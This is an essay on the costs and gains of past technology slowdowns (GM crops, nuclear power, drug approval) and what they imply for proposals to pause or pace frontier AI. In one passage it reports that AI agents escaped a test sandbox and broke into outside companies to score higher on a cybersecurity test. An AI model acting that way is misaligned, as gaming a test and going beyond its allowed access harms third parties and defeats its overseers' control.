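# What past technology slowdowns cost and gained, and what that says about pausing frontier AI

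## Technology slowdowns and the proposals to pause AI

A technology slowdown is any policy or pressure that makes a technology arrive or spread later than it otherwise would. Some slowdowns are deliberate, while others happen because regulators grow cautious, costs rise or voters become afraid. In the two most discussed cases, the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops for more than five years around the turn of the century, and most rich countries had almost stopped ordering nuclear plants by the end of the 1980s.

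People now cite both cases in the dispute over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Opponents of an AI pause (a halt to the training or release of more capable frontier AI, for a fixed time or until some condition is met) point to the deaths and lost income they attribute to delayed crops and missing reactors. Supporters answer that other restraints on technology have worked, or that a technology that might kill everyone shouldn't be compared with crops and reactors. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different kinds of slowdown in mind and make different assumptions about what would have happened without one.

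### Four ways to slow a technology

Under slow approval, a developer cannot sell a product until a regulator approves it, which takes years. The usual example is Golden Rice, which is engineered to supply vitamin A. Its developers applied to regulators in Bangladesh in 2017 and were still waiting years later. It is hard to hold anyone responsible for such a delay, because nobody has to decide against the technology.

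Regulation can slow a technology without banning it, because each new requirement makes it more expensive, until fewer firms find it worth pursuing. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American regulators ordered changes to reactors that were already half built. Utilities paid for the rework and for the interest on their loans while the work was done.

A moratorium is a formal or agreed halt to an activity, with or without an end date. The European halt to crop approvals that began in 1998 was a moratorium, although no law declared it. A group of governments announced that they would block new authorisations.

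A phase-out is the planned closure of a technology already in use. Germany, for example, phased out nuclear power and shut its last three reactors in April 2023. Phase-outs are the easiest slowdowns to measure because the plants existed and their past output is on record. For a reactor never built or a crop never planted, the analyst also has to estimate the output.

Real slowdowns can change from one kind to another. The European moratorium formally ended in 2004, but what followed looked much like slow approval.

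### Genetically modified crops

In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared one of the first genetically engineered crops, the Flavr Savr, a tomato designed to soften slowly. In 1996 American farmers began to plant engineered soybeans, maize and cotton on a large scale. Most of these plants either tolerated a weedkiller or made their own insecticide. European authorities had also approved several such crops, but approvals stopped in October 1998. In June 1999 five governments, including France and Italy, said they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, and its panel found in 2006 that Europe had caused undue delay. The European Commission had already resumed approvals in May 2004, starting with an imported sweet corn. Since 2015 each member state has been free to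 ban cultivation on its own territory, and more than half have done so.

In 2000, Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, plant scientists working in Switzerland and Germany, reported that they had engineered rice to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Lack of the vitamin blinds and kills young children in poor countries. The early version of this "Golden Rice" contained little beta-carotene, but a much richer version followed in 2005. The Philippines issued the first permit for commercial growing in 2021, and a Philippine court revoked it in 2024. Critics and defenders of regulation disagree about how much of the 21 years between the first paper and the first permit to blame on regulators and how much on plant breeding. Published estimates of the loss depend heavily on that division.

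### Nuclear power

Nuclear reactors began to supply public grids in the 1950s, and utilities ordered them rapidly through the 1960s and early 1970s. American orders peaked in 1973 and had almost ceased by 1978, as electricity demand grew more slowly and construction costs rose. This decline came before the first famous accident, which matters for any estimate of the losses caused by fear of accidents.

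In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down but released little radiation. In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread fallout across Europe. Italians voted against nuclear power the next year, and the country's last plants closed in 1990. France and Japan kept building reactors for some time. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Japan took all its reactors offline within fourteen months, and Germany abandoned its plan to run its reactors longer.

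Nuclear power is undergoing a partial revival. Japan has restarted more than a dozen reactors. In December 2023 more than twenty governments pledged to work towards tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. Two new American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, started commercial service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original budget. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy power from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had closed in 2019, once its owner restarts it. Separate studies estimate how much nuclear power's lean decades worsened air pollution and raised electricity prices, but researchers disagree about how much of the decline was due to regulation.

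### What people propose for AI

Proposals to pause AI call for pauses of anywhere from two weeks to several decades. The best known, which is also the oldest, is an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. It called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 50,000 people signed within two months, but the leading companies continued training their models. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 of the early signers and heard from 37. Almost none had much hope of an actual six-month pause when they signed. They wanted to give cautious developers some cover, push regulators to act and get the public's attention. The sample is small and self-selected, but it is evidence against the idea that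 the letter's supporters had a worked-out policy.

The next big letter, "Pacing the Frontier", was more modest. Employees of the leading AI companies published it on July 28, 2026. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signers, some of them senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever becomes necessary. Reece (2026) quotes the letter's central phrase, that society "may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks". A person could sign in support of having that option while thinking that nobody should use it yet.

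OpenAI had disclosed an incident the week before that gave the letter some urgency. Its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training.

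Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed plan from inside the industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) calls for a slowdown and explicitly not a pause. It gives two reasons for acting now: AI has begun to speed up the research that produces the next AI, and the OpenAI incident suggested what a more capable swarm of agents might do. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense because nobody could have used the time. He compares studying the dangers of advanced AI on the models of that day to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He argues that today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

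The September plan has three steps. First, companies embed outside evaluators with the same access as employees. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments' help where competition law is an obstacle. Third, the United States seeks an understanding with China and other authoritarian governments, as far as compliance can be verified. Model training continues throughout. In the November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not get there first and that the benefits are great, and he believes safe development is possible. The essay outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the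 frontier as a whole.

The speed limit is a waiting period during which developers may not use a new frontier model to make future models more capable. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. This is one of the few concrete reports of what an AI company did with the extra time from a delay, though it comes from the company and concerns security, which is only part of the problem. Häggström (2026), one of the critics who want a full stop, compares the situation to driving in thick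 fog near the Grand Canyon, and the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

Between the waiting period and a full stop lie several schemes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, sets out four of them, most of which work by restricting what a company does with its compute, the chips and data centres that train and run models:

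- a temporary pause, with all compute going to serve customers;
- floors under two uses of compute, with at least 70 percent going to customers and 25 percent to safety research that the company publishes (the group's example figures), which would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable;
- a lag, nine months in the example, on the models that a company may use for its own AI research;
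- a ceiling on the risk of existential catastrophe that each company may run, say 1 percent a month, with outside assessors as judges.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes the same group's longer plan for governments, Plan A. The United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work). They would not pause AI development until 2035, when AI had reached the level of top human experts, and would resume it five years later, in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres in the meantime.

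Other proposals would end a pause only when a condition is met. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, would prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running with clear rules for reviewing models. The bill defines superintelligence as any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, which is well short of what the word normally means. Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thinks the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), from the free-market R Street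 Institute, objects among other things that the pause is "indeterminate". This is fair, because the agency could take as long as it likes to write its rules, and the pause could become a slow approval process that no one voted for.

The longest proposed halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley whose researchers think that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose that governments build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop frontier AI everywhere, and then use it. The halt would last, potentially for decades, until researchers had justified confidence that work could resume without catastrophe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial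 Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid any training run above $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. By 2025, companies had already released some models whose training took several times more than the upper limit. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about half a million dollars in 2025, outside a monitored site.

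The draft also restricts research. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) explains that a limit on computing power alone would not amount to a pause, because better training data and algorithms would keep improving the models developers could still train under the limit.

Existing AI would stay in use under the treaty. None of the proposals is clearly a phase-out, though the definition in the Sanders-Casar bill leaves this open to argument. Amodei's waiting period most resembles slow approval with a short, fixed deadline, while the Berkeley treaty is a full moratorium. An estimate of the losses from a twenty-year delay is therefore poor evidence against a 90-day wait, but much more relevant to a halt that may last for decades. The history of earlier moratoria offers some evidence about how such a halt would end, if it ended at all.

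### How to cost a slowdown

Every estimate of the losses from a slowdown follows roughly the same steps. The analyst first chooses a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the slowdown, and uses it to calculate the lost output, such as tonnes of rice, kilowatt-hours or doses. The analyst then converts that output into deaths, years of life or money to get the forgone benefit, which is what people would have gained without the slowdown. Last, the analyst subtracts the harm that the slowdown avoided. Published figures often leave out this subtraction, or treat the harm as zero because none came to light.

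An invented case shows how much depends on the first step. A fever kills 1,000 children a year in some country. A new vaccine would prevent all those deaths if everyone took it, but the regulator holds it back for five years of further tests. The tests reveal a fault that would have killed 300 old people in each year of full use, and the makers correct it. Each child who dies of the fever loses 60 years of life, and each old person killed by the fault would have lost 10.

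In the simplest counterfactual, everyone is vaccinated from the first day. The delay then led to the deaths of 5,000 children and saved 1,500 old people, a net loss of 3,500 lives. But perhaps the factory couldn't have produced a dose for the first three years, so the regulator is responsible for only two years of the delay. Or perhaps vaccine coverage would have risen evenly from zero to 100% over ten years. Or perhaps doctors had a cheap drug that saved 800 of the 1,000 children with or without the vaccine.

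| Counterfactual | Deaths from the delay | Deaths avoided | Net deaths | Net life years lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone vaccinated at once | 5,000 | 1,500 | 3,500 | 285,000 |
| No doses for the first three years | 2,000 | 600 | 1,400 | 114,000 |
| Coverage rises over ten years, count stops when the delay ends | 1,250 | 375 | 875 | 71,250 |
| A cheap drug already saves 800 of 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | −500 | 45,000 |

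Every row covers the same vaccine and the same five years, but the estimates range from 3,500 lives lost to 500 saved. Counting deaths more carefully would not show which row is right, because the rows rest on different assumptions about events that never happened.

The figure in the third row also depends on when the count stops. It stops on the day the regulator relents, when coverage would have reached only half the population without the delay. If the count continued for another ten years, until everyone had the vaccine in both versions of history, the fever deaths would again come to 5,000. The delay makes the whole rise in coverage happen five years later, so the country eventually loses the equivalent of five years of full coverage. An estimate that ends at the present day can therefore understate a loss that is still accumulating.

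In the last row, whether the delay was worth it depends on the unit. A life year is one year of one person's life, so each death loses as many life years as the person would otherwise have lived. The delay was worth it when counted in deaths but not in life years, because the people it saved were old and the people who died because of it were young. Health economists often count illness too, using the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. If the fever also leaves some children deaf, and deafness has a weight of 0.2, then 50 years of deafness for one child counts as 10 DALYs. The weights come from surveys, and people who live with a condition often dispute them.

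Analysts usually measure forgone benefits in money when those benefits are something other than health, such as farm income or cheaper electricity. This lets them add different kinds of benefits together, but it requires putting a dollar value on a life. American agencies use more than $10 million for each death avoided. Analysts who work in money normally also discount future benefits, so a gain in thirty years counts for less than the same gain today. Over several decades, the discount rate can affect the result as much as any figure in the table.

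Anyone assessing an AI pause in advance has to forecast both the benefit it would forgo and the harm it would avoid, whereas in the vaccine example somebody could at least have counted the children who caught the fever. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, even a short delay would forgo a large benefit. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up beneficial AI, but they hold that a 10 percent chance of human extinction, a figure they take from surveys of expert opinion, would be reason enough for it.

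## The case against a pause: slowing technology has cost more than it saved

Many opponents of a pause think societies usually underestimate the harm of slowing a technology. People notice the harm a technology does but overlook the harm of not having it. Officials are also blamed far more often for approving dangerous products than for holding back good ones. Opponents cite delayed crops and unbuilt reactors as evidence that these habits can kill many people. They expect AI to provoke the same fears and incentives, and they think slowing it would be a worse mistake because AI could do more good than crops or reactors.

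Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, made this argument most bluntly in his October 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Fortune (2023) quotes his claims that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths an unbuilt AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". A separate Fortune (2023) article raised the lives that AI could "just as theoretically" end. That reply is fair, because the lives saved and the lives lost are both forecasts. But Andreessen may still be right that slowing AI would lead to deaths, and others have argued this more carefully.

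### Deaths that nobody sees

Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, uses the term "invisible graveyard" for people who would have lived if a regulator had approved a good drug sooner. A family may well find out and sue if a bad drug kills someone, but if the person dies two years before a cure reaches the market, the family blames the disease. In *Peltzman Revisited* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), Tabarrok argues that people therefore undercount the harm from longer trials, which biases decisions towards delay.

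The same post describes the economist Casey Mulligan's argument that people who can't get a new product use a substitute, often one that nobody has tested. Before the COVID vaccines arrived, the substitutes included closed schools and cancelled medical appointments, and the drug regulator had no authority over either. Similarly, a utility that doesn't build a reactor may burn more coal.

This is a good argument for counting forgone benefits, but it doesn't show that the errors all come from too much caution. Leaded petrol and coal smoke killed people for decades, and no doctor could say which patients had died of them. Those victims were as hard to see as the people in Tabarrok's graveyard, but they died because a technology was in use. A society that reacts only to visible deaths will be too slow to restrict some things as well as too slow to approve others.

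### Why regulators prefer to wait

In remarks quoted by Econlib, the economist Milton Friedman said that a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official who approves another thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects around 1960, will lose their job. If the official turns down a drug that might have saved millions, he said, "nobody's going to know about those millions of lives". A former FDA inspector quoted by FEE, a free-market foundation, said that approving any new drug leaves you "wide open for attack". In 1974 Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, said he couldn't find a single case of a congressional committee investigating the agency's failure to approve a drug.

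The Cato Institute (2016) extends the argument to every "gatekeeper" regulator, meaning one that must approve a product before anyone can sell it. It also explains why companies hurt by a delay don't complain more. They hesitate to antagonise the agency or alarm their investors, so they mostly provide the extra data and wait. Mistaken delays are also harder to discover than mistaken approvals, because nobody can observe how patients would have done on a drug they never took.

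*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* concedes an exception in AIDS patients, who were organised and loud and gave officials some trouble for withholding drugs. The agency later created a faster route for drugs against life-threatening diseases, and in 1992 Congress let it charge companies fees to pay for quicker reviews. Review times fell a good deal. So the bias towards delay seems to weaken when the people harmed by a delay know that it is harming them.

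Most of these accounts come from free-market institutes, but the incentives they describe are plausible, and Schmidt's remark is an admission from inside the agency. We can infer from incentives which way the agency errs, but not how many good drugs came late or how many bad ones the same caution kept out.

### From crops and reactors to AI

Opponents of a pause extend the argument from drugs to crops and nuclear power, where they say excessive caution left children without vitamin A and city dwellers breathing coal smoke. AI for Less Suffering quotes Andreessen's claim that people invented the precautionary principle to stop nuclear power from spreading. The principle calls for protective measures before there is full proof of harm. Andreessen's history is doubtful, since scholars usually trace the principle to West German clean-air policy in the early 1970s. How many people died because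 of the two slowdowns, and how many of those deaths were due to regulation, are separate questions, and published estimates differ widely.

The most careful argument that AI would go the same way is Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). Barnett (not the Barnett behind the "off switch" proposal) estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years through legal restrictions with no fixed end. He thought this could happen through a law that imposes the delay outright, the extension of a temporary halt (as with Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011), or rules so strict that they amount to a ban.

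Barnett expects a temporary pause to continue by default, because many people fear an AI that hides its intentions even under close examination. If the law requires companies to prove that their system isn't doing this, Barnett doubts that they could do it in six months, or perhaps even in decades. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so the longer it lasted, the bigger the sudden jump in capability when it ended. That would give officials another reason not to end it. People who wanted to protect jobs might also support keeping the ban.

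A long pause would also need more enforcement over time. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, so even if an international ban raised hardware prices by 1,000 percent, a decade of progress might cancel the increase. Better algorithms would cut costs further. Barnett tentatively concludes that only a global police state could plausibly sustain a pause for more than a few decades.

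Some people do want a long pause. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a plan for a global pause "hopefully lasting decades", which its supporters might also try to "fortify" so that it could last indefinitely. Barnett's essay argues against only this kind of pause. Barnett expressed considerable uncertainty about brief pauses, and was sympathetic to licences for powerful AI systems and compulsory insurance for their makers.

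The lopsided incentives also apply to some proposals much more than others. An official at the new agency in the Sanders-Casar bill would be in the position Friedman describes, with far more to lose by saying yes than by saying no. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days ends unless somebody extends it, so the technology goes ahead if officials do nothing. AI companies and their investors also readily complain in public, as Andreessen did in his manifesto.

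### If the benefits are larger

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, explain why the gains from AI could be far larger than those from a crop or a power plant. In an ordinary economy, people can reinvest what they produce in machines and research, but they can't use it to manufacture more workers. AI that could do nearly all human work would remove that limit. In the simplest version of their model, output is

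$$Y = A K^{\beta}$$

where $K$ is the stock of capital, including the computers that now do the work, $A$ is the level of technology, and $\beta$ measures how strongly output responds to capital.

Suppose the economy doubles its investment in both capital and research. Technology improves by much less than double because ideas get harder to find. An estimate from American data implies a factor of $2^{0.32}$, or about 1.25. Output then grows in the long run by a factor of $2^{\beta + 0.32}$, where $\beta$ measures how strongly output responds to capital. Output more than doubles if $\beta$ is above 0.68. If twice as many machines can do twice as much work, $\beta$ is about 1, so the extra output funds still more investment and growth speeds up.

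Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds at about even that widespread automation would bring economic growth of more than 30 percent a year by the end of this century. At that rate, the world economy would double in under three years. They warned against placing much confidence in their estimate, partly because it applies growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them. In 2025, they and Barnett founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so all three now have a commercial stake in the question.

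*AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses this kind of growth model to answer people who say they favour technology in general, with AI as the only exception. The essay argues that if AI comes to drive most innovation, pausing it now would be like pausing electricity in 1880, when electricity was technically just one technology among many.

If that is right, a delay would forgo large benefits. Whether it would be a mistake also depends on the harm it avoids, which may grow along with the benefits. AI that could do the work of every medical researcher could presumably do the work of every weapons designer too. Large benefits alone therefore don't show that a delay would be a mistake, unless the risk is small or there is some other reason to expect caution to fail. Opponents of a pause often look for that reason in history.

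### Are the famous slowdowns typical?

Robin Hanson, also an economist at George Mason, makes the most general version of the historical argument in *This Time Is Always Different* (Overcoming Bias). He writes that the last few centuries brought many huge changes, most of them unprecedented in some respect. The people who wanted to block each one had usually welcomed some earlier changes, and they could always describe a scenario in which the new one led to huge losses. Where they did block a change for a time, that has "on average gone quite badly for those regions". So Hanson wants concrete reasons to think AI will be unusually bad.

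Hanson denies that AIs will merge into a single agent or that they are a new alien species. He doesn't see why other differences people cite, such as the speed of the change or the possibility that AIs will lie, should make AI a special case. He would insure people against losing their jobs and make modest use of legal liability to deter the worse outcomes.

The argument is about how slowdowns turn out on average, so testing it requires a sample of slowdowns chosen without regard to their outcomes. Crops and nuclear power are famous in this debate because people believe that slowing them did serious harm. Suppose governments have slowed 100 technologies, and 15 of the slowdowns caused many deaths. Someone looking for examples of harmful slowdowns would find some of those 15, but could have found the same examples if 60 of the 100 had been harmful. The examples prove that harmful slowdowns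 happen, but give almost no evidence of how common they are.

Harmful slowdowns are also easier to recognise than useful ones. Analysts can estimate what Europe lost by restricting modified crops because American farmers planted them without disaster. If every country had refused a technology that would have been disastrous, nobody would have seen the disaster, and the refusal might now look like superstition. Some people are alive because somebody stopped a dangerous technology, but they are as hard to identify as the dead in Tabarrok's invisible graveyard.

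Thalidomide shows how much luck it takes to find the benefits of a delay. The FDA didn't approve the drug at the time, although Friedman used it as the classic case of a bad approval. From 1960 onwards, a reviewer named Frances Kelsey kept asking the company for more data, and during the delay doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to birth defects. Americans know that Kelsey's caution prevented harm because other countries had allowed the drug and thousands of children there were born with deformities.

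Readers of Overcoming Bias raised versions of this problem with Hanson. One argued that opponents of a change usually win when they are right, so the changes that do happen are mostly good, and their record isn't evidence that opposition is usually mistaken. Another pointed out that Hanson's evidence comes from regions that could be compared with their neighbours, while a global pause on AI would leave no neighbour to compare with. A third asked what had been "blocked indefinitely", and Hanson named nuclear energy as the classic example. The reader answered that the United States alone has 94 operating reactors, and Hanson replied that the potential was vastly larger. He may be right, but nuclear energy is only one case, and people choose it because of how it turned out.

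Hanson also claims that no committee has ever had the power to hold back a big change until it seemed good and then let it through. The FDA does roughly this for drugs, one at a time, and approves dozens of new ones a year, though a drug is a much smaller change than AI.

A fair sample would still leave a difficulty. Suppose a share $p$ of slowdowns prevents a harm of size $S$, and the rest are regulatory false alarms, meaning that the technology was safe after all, each with a cost of $c$. Slowing things down pays on average if

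$$pS > (1-p)c$$

If only one slowdown in twenty is justified, that one has to prevent more than 19 times the harm each false alarm causes for the slowdowns to do more good than harm overall. Few ordinary products are dangerous enough for that, but a technology that might kill everyone could be. Even a long record of false alarms therefore wouldn't settle whether to pause frontier AI.

### Small risk, or a risk worth taking

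Some opponents of a pause believe the risk is small. Hanson puts the chance that a fast AI takeoff ends the world at less than 1 percent, as Hanania reports in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*. Hanson is calm partly because of his values. He regards AIs as our descendants and expects them to win conflicts with us, as descendants do. Someone who would consider that outcome a catastrophe can accept all of Hanson's historical claims and still want a pause.

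In 2023 Barnett thought AI could plausibly turn out well by default, and complained that the arguments for catastrophe were "divorced from any firm empirical evidence" about real AI systems. That complaint is weaker now that OpenAI's agents have cheated on a test by breaking out of the test environment and into other companies' systems, although this is still far from killing everyone.

Other opponents accept that the danger is real and would go ahead anyway. Bostrom reaches a similar view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), at least when considering the interests of people alive today, who will otherwise die of something else. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous wolajacy goes further. The essay reverses a slogan of the pause movement to say "if no one builds it, everyone dies", and calls never developing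 superintelligence a worse fate than "even a moderate existential risk".

This position rests mainly on the claim that a pause would become permanent, and relies little on the history of crops or reactors. According to wolajacy, AI progress comes from the long-run fall in the price of computing and from the enormous sums investors have recently spent. Investors are easily scared, so a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a period when money and interest dry up, and the spending would be hard to restart. Progress would then depend only on the slow improvement in computers.

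The field recovered from the AI winters that began in the 1970s and the late 1980s, though it had much less money to lose then. If computers keep getting cheaper, another winter should delay superintelligence, but it is much less clear why it would prevent it. Barnett worried about almost the opposite, that AI would become so cheap that only a police state could stop people from building it. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) compares the fear of never restarting after a pause to a person on fire not wanting the flames put out in case they can never get warm again, and finds it a little crazy.

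## Two defences of a pause: restraint has worked, and AI's risks are of another kind

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained of a double standard. People who feared that AI might kill everyone had spent about fifteen years trying to design a perfectly benevolent superintelligence, but dismissed getting anyone to slow down as far too ambitious. Grace suspected that many of them saw slowing a technology as "a radical and unheard-of move".

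Supporters of a pause have two answers to people who cite crops and reactors, and they often give both at once. One is that societies have held back valuable technologies many times before, so a pause is possible and bearable. The other is that caution about crops and reactors was a mistake, but AI is dangerous in a way they never were. Someone can consistently believe both, but the decline of nuclear power is reassuring on the first view and an error on the second, so evidence for one answer isn't automatically evidence for the other.

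### Technologies people have held back

Grace lists technologies that seem to have advanced or spread much more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics. The list includes nuclear energy, genetically modified crops, fracking, human cloning, new recreational drugs, a good deal of medical research, and geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet, for example by releasing reflective particles high in the atmosphere). Grace only guesses that these have substantial economic value, and adds that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons may also belong on the list or may not be useful.

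Human genetic modification is perhaps the most interesting example, because governments barely coordinated over it. Grace thinks it would make countries more competitive, yet hardly anyone pursues it, and China imprisoned a scientist who had edited babies' genes. The economic incentive may be weaker than Grace suggests, though, because any gain would take at least twenty years to reach the labour market.

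Grace also doubts that economic pressure is as strong as people think. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. If penicillin could be delayed eleven years when nobody was trying to stop it, perhaps no technology is inevitable. This argument applies better to neglected technologies than to frontier AI, which has attracted enormous investment.

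Coordination doesn't always require a treaty. Grace points out that the whole world avoids eating sand because almost nobody would gain from eating it. If superintelligence would probably destroy whoever built it, building it would be in nobody's interest either. But the danger only deters people who believe in it, and many AI developers either don't or think the risk is worth taking.

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, has collected similar cases, which the group calls resisted technological temptations. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023) starts with someone in 1978 who learns that no American reactor begun after that year will enter service until 2023. This person might expect a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state in between. What happened, in Heninger's account, is that regulators kept tightening the rules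 until new plants made no economic sense, and the rest of the economy carried on. Growth was probably slower than it would have been, but the 45 years were "hardly catastrophic". (Weak demand had helped to end most orders by 1978, so the regulators may deserve less of the credit or blame.)

Heninger uses these cases to answer Barnett's warning that only a global police state could keep AI paused for very long. Most industries innovate in a few cities, and when regulation crushes one of these clusters, it typically doesn't re-form in another country. AI also depends on chips that very few companies can make. Better algorithms might eventually let people train dangerous models on ordinary computers, but Heninger expects algorithms to improve much more slowly once money and talent have moved to other industries. Most of the global halts in the collection have lasted about 50 years, which Heninger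 considers useful evidence about a pause of a century, but not about one of a thousand years.

### Possible, but was it wise?

The first example on Grace's list would fit just as well in Tabarrok's invisible graveyard. The FDA banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The agency was responding to a small trial in the 1960s, in which several children developed rheumatic fever after vaccination, the disease the vaccine was supposed to prevent. A ban of almost three decades was still a drastic response, though it is hard to know how many people died because of it. Nobody had brought a strep A vaccine to market by 2025, twenty years after the ban ended, so the science may have been the bigger obstacle.

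Heninger's collection includes a similar case, human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. Ethical rules have made these trials very rare. If challenge trials had brought the COVID vaccines forward by even a month, many thousands more people might have survived.

Cases like these show that societies can hold back something valuable, but opponents of a pause complain about the same cases. Grace describes slowing technology out of "even probably-excessive caution" as commonplace, and Andreessen would presumably agree. Heninger is right that American society survived its long gap in reactor building, but a country can survive, and even grow richer every year, while coal smoke kills thousands of people who would have lived if it had built more reactors.

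Other cases are weak evidence because the technology was probably a poor investment anyway, and nobody gave up something they still badly wanted because of its dangers. Heninger mentions Project Orion, a proposed spaceship propelled by nuclear bombs exploding behind it. The United States also spent fifteen years on a nuclear-powered bomber before cancelling it in 1961, by which time long-range missiles could do the job. In 1963 it put hundreds of millions of copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, then lost interest because communications satellites worked better. Soviet planners never built their proposed national computer network, largely because ministries fought over who would control it.

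Hindsight can also make us overlook real restraint. Once people have abandoned a technology, we easily assume that it would never have worked, and historians write much more about the weapons that states built than about the ones they decided against. Thirty or more governments have considered or started nuclear weapons programmes, and most gave up, which few people in the 1950s would have predicted.

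A bigger problem for the comparison is that no single company stood to collect most of the benefits of the earlier technologies. A reactor that replaces a coal plant protects the lungs of everyone downwind, but those people don't pay the utility for it. Similarly, a vaccine maker earns only a small part of what an earlier end to a pandemic is worth. So companies had much less reason to push ahead than the very large value to society suggests. AI companies charge their customers directly, and each new model helps pay for the next one, whereas the developers of a nuclear-powered bomber had nothing to sell until it flew. Past restraint is therefore weaker evidence about AI than the sums at stake suggest.

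### Can protest stop a technology?

Campaigners against modified crops had been organising in Europe since the 1980s. There had been no accident involving the crops, but the campaigners were ready when large American shipments began to arrive in 1996, during a food scare over mad cow disease. Within three years they had won a moratorium, against the wishes of some large companies. The German government extended the lives of the country's nuclear reactors in 2010, a decision worth tens of billions of euros to their owners. It reversed that decision the next year, after the Fukushima accident and huge demonstrations.

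Protest probably mattered in both places, but it is unclear how much. A campaign's influence is how much the protests raised the chance of the outcome. Green parties sat in the French and German governments by the end of the 1990s and might have blocked modified crops without any protests. The German government might also have closed its reactors after Fukushima without them.

Both campaigns also concerned products that companies were already selling, whereas people who want to stop superintelligence think it must be stopped before anyone builds it. Geoengineering is a closer match in this respect. Researchers at Harvard planned to release a kilogram or two of mineral dust from a balloon to study how it scattered sunlight. They called off a test flight in Sweden in 2021 after environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the indigenous Saami people, objected, and they abandoned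 the project in 2024. But Heninger's claim that opposition has prevented even research on geoengineering now looks too strong, because a British government agency announced in 2025 that it would fund small outdoor experiments.

### Bets that risk everything

The second defence depends on the difference between losses a society can recover from and losses it can't, not on whether any of these cases was wise. Gambling is the easiest way to explain the difference.

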